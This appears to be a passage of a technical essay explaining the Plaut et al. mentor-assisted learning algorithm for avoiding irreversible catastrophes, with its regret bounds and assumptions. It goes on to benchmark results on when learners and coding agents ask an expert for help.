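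The restriction to the same action in step 4 is essential. Suppose the mentor drove forward when 3 metres from the stairwell and turned back when 0.5 metres from it. The robot is now 1 metre from the stairwell, the limit ε is 0.6 metres, and the default learner proposes driving forward. The nearest stored state is 0.5 metres from the robot, but the mentor turned back there. The nearest state where the mentor drove forward is 2 metres from the robot, so the robot asks for help. Under Chernova and Veloso's distance test, which ignores what the teacher did in the nearest state, the robot would have driven on.

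Plaut and colleagues fully specify one possible default learner. It keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies and picks one of two actions at random, with probability proportional to the total weight of the policies that choose it. Whenever it sees the mentor's answer, it multiplies the weight of every policy that disagrees by about 0.37. In the general algorithm, the learner takes action a in step 6 even if the mentor has just named a different action. The proof still holds because the check in step 4 has already limited the harm, but following the mentor's answer seems better.

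### Three reductions

The guarantee comes from three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The table shows how they apply to an example with a million steps, two actions, 32 candidate policies, L = 1 and states in a range of length 1.

| Problem | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Predict the mentor's action and see every answer | At most 5 mistakes |
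| Predict it and see answers only after asking | At most 158 mistakes on average, with 31,600 questions |
| Avoid catastrophe | Added risk of at most 0.16, with about 34,000 questions |
| Collect reward in an environment with traps | At most about 158,000 less than the mentor, out of a possible million |

To get from the first problem to the second, the default learner asks at random on an average of k of the T steps and learns only from those. If it makes at most R(k) mistakes on the sampled steps, it makes at most (T/k)·R(k) mistakes overall on average, because each sampled step represents T/k steps. Here that is 31.6 × 5 = 158. This argument relies on the mentor's policy being in the known class. Without that assumption, typical learners have regret on the order of √T even when they see every answer, which Plaut and colleagues note would be too large for the final result.

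The familiarity check then limits how much risk each mistake can add. If the learner takes action a without having to ask the mentor, the mentor has already taken a in some state within ε of the current one. By local generalisation, the risk of a is at most Lε higher than that of the mentor's action. With ε = 0.001, the 158 mistakes add at most 0.158 to the total risk.

The check also triggers only a limited number of questions. If the default learner proposed the mentor's action in two unfamiliar states, and that action was the same in both, the states must be more than ε apart. Otherwise, the mentor's answer in the earlier state would have made the later one familiar. A range of length 1 has room for about 1,000 such states per action, or 2,000 in total. In the remaining unfamiliar states, the default learner proposed the wrong action, and there are at most 158 of these on average. Random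 questions make up nearly all of the 34,000 questions.

### Regret from states and regret from actions

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and answers a question that the 2024 paper left open. The learner now has to collect rewards between 0 and 1 in a Markov decision process, and Plaut and colleagues compare its total with what the mentor would collect in a separate run from the same start. They split the difference by adding and subtracting the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's states:

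regret = [mentor's reward in the mentor's states − mentor's reward in the learner's states] + [mentor's reward in the learner's states − learner's reward in the learner's states].

The first bracket is the state-based regret and the second is the action-based regret. When a robot falls down the stairwell early in a run, nearly all its regret is state-based, because no action earns anything at the bottom. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee of mentor-level reward can fail to cover state-based regret, because it compares the learner with the mentor starting from the learner's present state.

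The action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, because the reward per step is at most 1. The state-based regret is harder to bound, since one bad action can affect every later state.

Let Δ_t be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the mentor's probability of being in the set at step t and the learner's. Both start from the same distribution, so Δ₁ is zero. At each later step, Δ grows by at most the drop in the probability of moving into some set when the learner's choice of action replaces the mentor's. The sum of these increases has to be small.

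The proof derives this from the guarantee about catastrophe. The probability of moving into a chosen set lies between 0 and 1, and it satisfies local generalisation if the transition probabilities do, so it can take the place of μ. The learner never observes μ, so it behaves the same way whatever μ stands for, and its guarantee holds for every choice of μ at once. If R is the bound on the total added risk, the increases in Δ add up to at most R, even with the worst set at every step. The learner's distribution over states therefore stays within R of the mentor's throughout the run, and the state-based regret is at most T·R. In the example, T·R is a million times 0.158, or 158,000, and the 158 mistakes add very little to it.

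The learner has to satisfy the guarantee for every possible μ, including the probability of getting to where the rewards are. Avoiding disaster in a building does not ensure a high reward there, since a robot that stood still might be perfectly safe and earn nothing.

### What the bounds come to

With n the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, and suitable choices of k and ε, both the regret and the number of questions are on the order of

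T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from other factors. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the rate of asking both tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this to be the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states. The table ignores the other factors.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Steps before the learner asks on only 1% of them |
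|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

At one decision per second, 10⁸ steps take about three years and 10¹² take about 32,000 years. Abbeel and Ng needed about twelve numbers to describe their helicopter.

The regret bound also contains L and the complexity of the policy class, so in ten dimensions it exceeds the largest possible loss even with the example's 32 policies. The formula for the number of questions includes the diameter of the region the learner visits, raised to the power n, so doubling the diameter of a ten-dimensional region multiplies that term by 1,024.

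Most of this seems to come from the size of the state space rather than from traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound has the same exponent, although it applies to continuous environments where a learner can recover from every error. In both cases the learner has to gather information throughout an n-dimensional space.

The learner can also reduce its risk by asking more questions. In one dimension, if the 2024 version asks about three times as many questions, on the order of 100,000 in a million steps, the added risk falls from the order of 0.03 to the order of 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors.

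### The mentor as the standard

The mentor in these papers need not be optimal, and the learner is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor. Suppose one safe corridor earns 0.5 per step and another earns 1, and the mentor always takes the first. The learner will also earn about 0.5 per step, and its regret will be close to zero because regret is measured against the mentor.

Kosoy compares the learner with the best possible policy rather than with the mentor, but requires an advisor who, in every state, never takes a fatal action and sometimes takes an optimal one. Plaut and colleagues' reward theorem has no such condition. If the mentor would fall into a trap halfway through the run, a learner that falls into it at the same point has no regret. In the 2024 paper, the mentor must always have at least some minimum chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes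 application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if they can't find one.

Because the learner aims to match the mentor, it also doesn't use rewards. The learners of Abbeel and Ng and of Walsh and colleagues surpassed their teachers by planning with rewards, but the mentor-matching learner needs no model of the environment and no optimistic guesses about untried actions.

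### How well must the learner recognise the unfamiliar?

The learner must be able to measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Suppose a gate sometimes blocks the top of the stairs, but the robot's description of its state omits the gate. If the mentor once drove forward with the gate closed, the robot will regard driving forward as familiar when the gate is open. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes the learner observes everything relevant.

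Whether local generalisation holds also depends on the mentor. Suppose driving forward is fatal within 5 centimetres of the stairs and harmless elsewhere. A mentor who drives forward until 6 centimetres from the edge makes L at least 100 per metre, since one centimetre separates an approved action from a fatal one. A mentor who always turns back at half a metre leaves a margin of 45 centimetres, so L is only about 2.2 per metre. A cautious mentor is therefore easier to learn from under the 2024 guarantee.

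The 2026 theorem requires more, because local generalisation must hold for where an action leads and not just for whether it is fatal. Two positions just either side of the point where the cautious mentor turns back are almost identical, but driving forward from one and turning back from the other lead to different places. On a continuous line, no finite L can cover this difference, because the two positions can be arbitrarily close. The assumption can hold only if the two actions have the same effects at the switch, or if the encoding keeps the positions on either side well apart. Such an encoding already contains much of what the learner was supposed to find out from the mentor. The learner doesn't need to have the encoding, but the learner's measure of distance must agree with it.

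The policy class also creates a computational problem. The default learner above replaces an infinite class with a finite set of representative policies and keeps a weight for each one. For a million steps, the set may contain up to (41 million)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension, which is about 10³⁸ for d = 5. Plaut and colleagues suggest adapting faster methods that exist for related problems.

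They also suggest a way to reduce the number of questions. Their learner starts with no data and learns only by asking, so its questions have to cover the whole space. Recordings made beforehand could cover much of it, as the demonstrations did for Abbeel and Ng's learner. The present model also leaves out learning from one's own bad experiences, such as becoming more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

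### Managing without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. Liaw and Plaut let their learner abstain instead of asking, for a known reward of zero. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a learner that abstains when an input looks unfamiliar can achieve sublinear regret, though the bound again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every input is far from all the safe ones, sublinear regret is impossible, because without a mentor's answers the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would earn more than zero.

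*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from an existing policy. Its algorithm, SOOPER, satisfies a safety constraint throughout learning, and its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The existing policy serves much like a mentor who is always available, but the agent learns in episodes, so the result does not cover a single run without resets.

### Testing when to hand over control

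The theory assumes that a learner can recognise unfamiliar states. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well current methods do this, using a benchmark called YRC-Bench (Yield and Request Control). In the benchmark, a novice that has mastered its training tasks faces different ones, such as larger mazes or harder video game levels. An expert who is good at the new tasks can take over at any step. A coordination policy decides who acts, and developers have to build it without access to the expert or the new tasks.

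The score is the reward minus a penalty for each step the expert controls. Suppose the expert earns 10 in a 50-step episode, or 0.2 per step. At a penalty weight of 0.5, each expert step subtracts half of that, 0.1. Leaving everything to the expert then scores 5, while a team that also earns 10 but uses the expert for only 20 steps scores 8. At a weight of 1, leaving everything to the expert scores about zero. The benchmark combines the results at several weights into one number.

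Most methods need a threshold, such as how unsure the novice must be before it hands control to the expert, but no test tasks are available for choosing it. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test. They train a weaker novice on only a few of the training tasks, use the real novice as its expert, and keep the threshold that works best for this pair on the full set of training tasks.

Researchers compared 23 methods for deciding when a novice should call an expert, using 19 environments: three sets of grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. Some methods measured the novice's confidence in its chosen action. Others used Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns a compact region around the training data and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. The simplest method called the expert at random, with a probability chosen in a simulated test.

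No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Calling the expert at random did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several. Measures of confidence clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten. This is discouraging for the theory, since Deep SVDD is the method closest to the theory's test of familiarity. However, Deep SVDD is only one detector, and unlike Plaut and colleagues' learner, it does not check whether the expert took the same action in a similar state.

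Danesh and colleagues estimated the best achievable score by using reinforcement learning to train a coordination policy with the real expert on the new tasks. Existing methods often scored well below this estimate, especially in the video games and with the robot arm. Choosing thresholds in the real test instead of the simulated one helped little in most environments, but replacing the simple threshold rules with policies learned in the real test brought large gains in ten. The rules themselves therefore seem to be the main weakness, at least in the environments tested. The simulated test may look more reliable than it is, because Danesh and colleagues left out several environments where they could not make the simulated novice weak in the right way.

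The expert in YRC-Bench is a program, each call to it carries the same penalty, and every task ends with a reset. The benchmark therefore measures whether a learner asks for help when it needs it, but not whether it can avoid errors that cannot be undone. Averaging rewards would also hide a rare disaster, so Plaut and colleagues multiply probabilities instead.

Language models have similar trouble judging when to ask. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. In April 2026, leading models scored 75–89% when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice that information was missing. Elfeki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can close this gap, so models can apparently learn when to ask even though their usual training did not teach them to.
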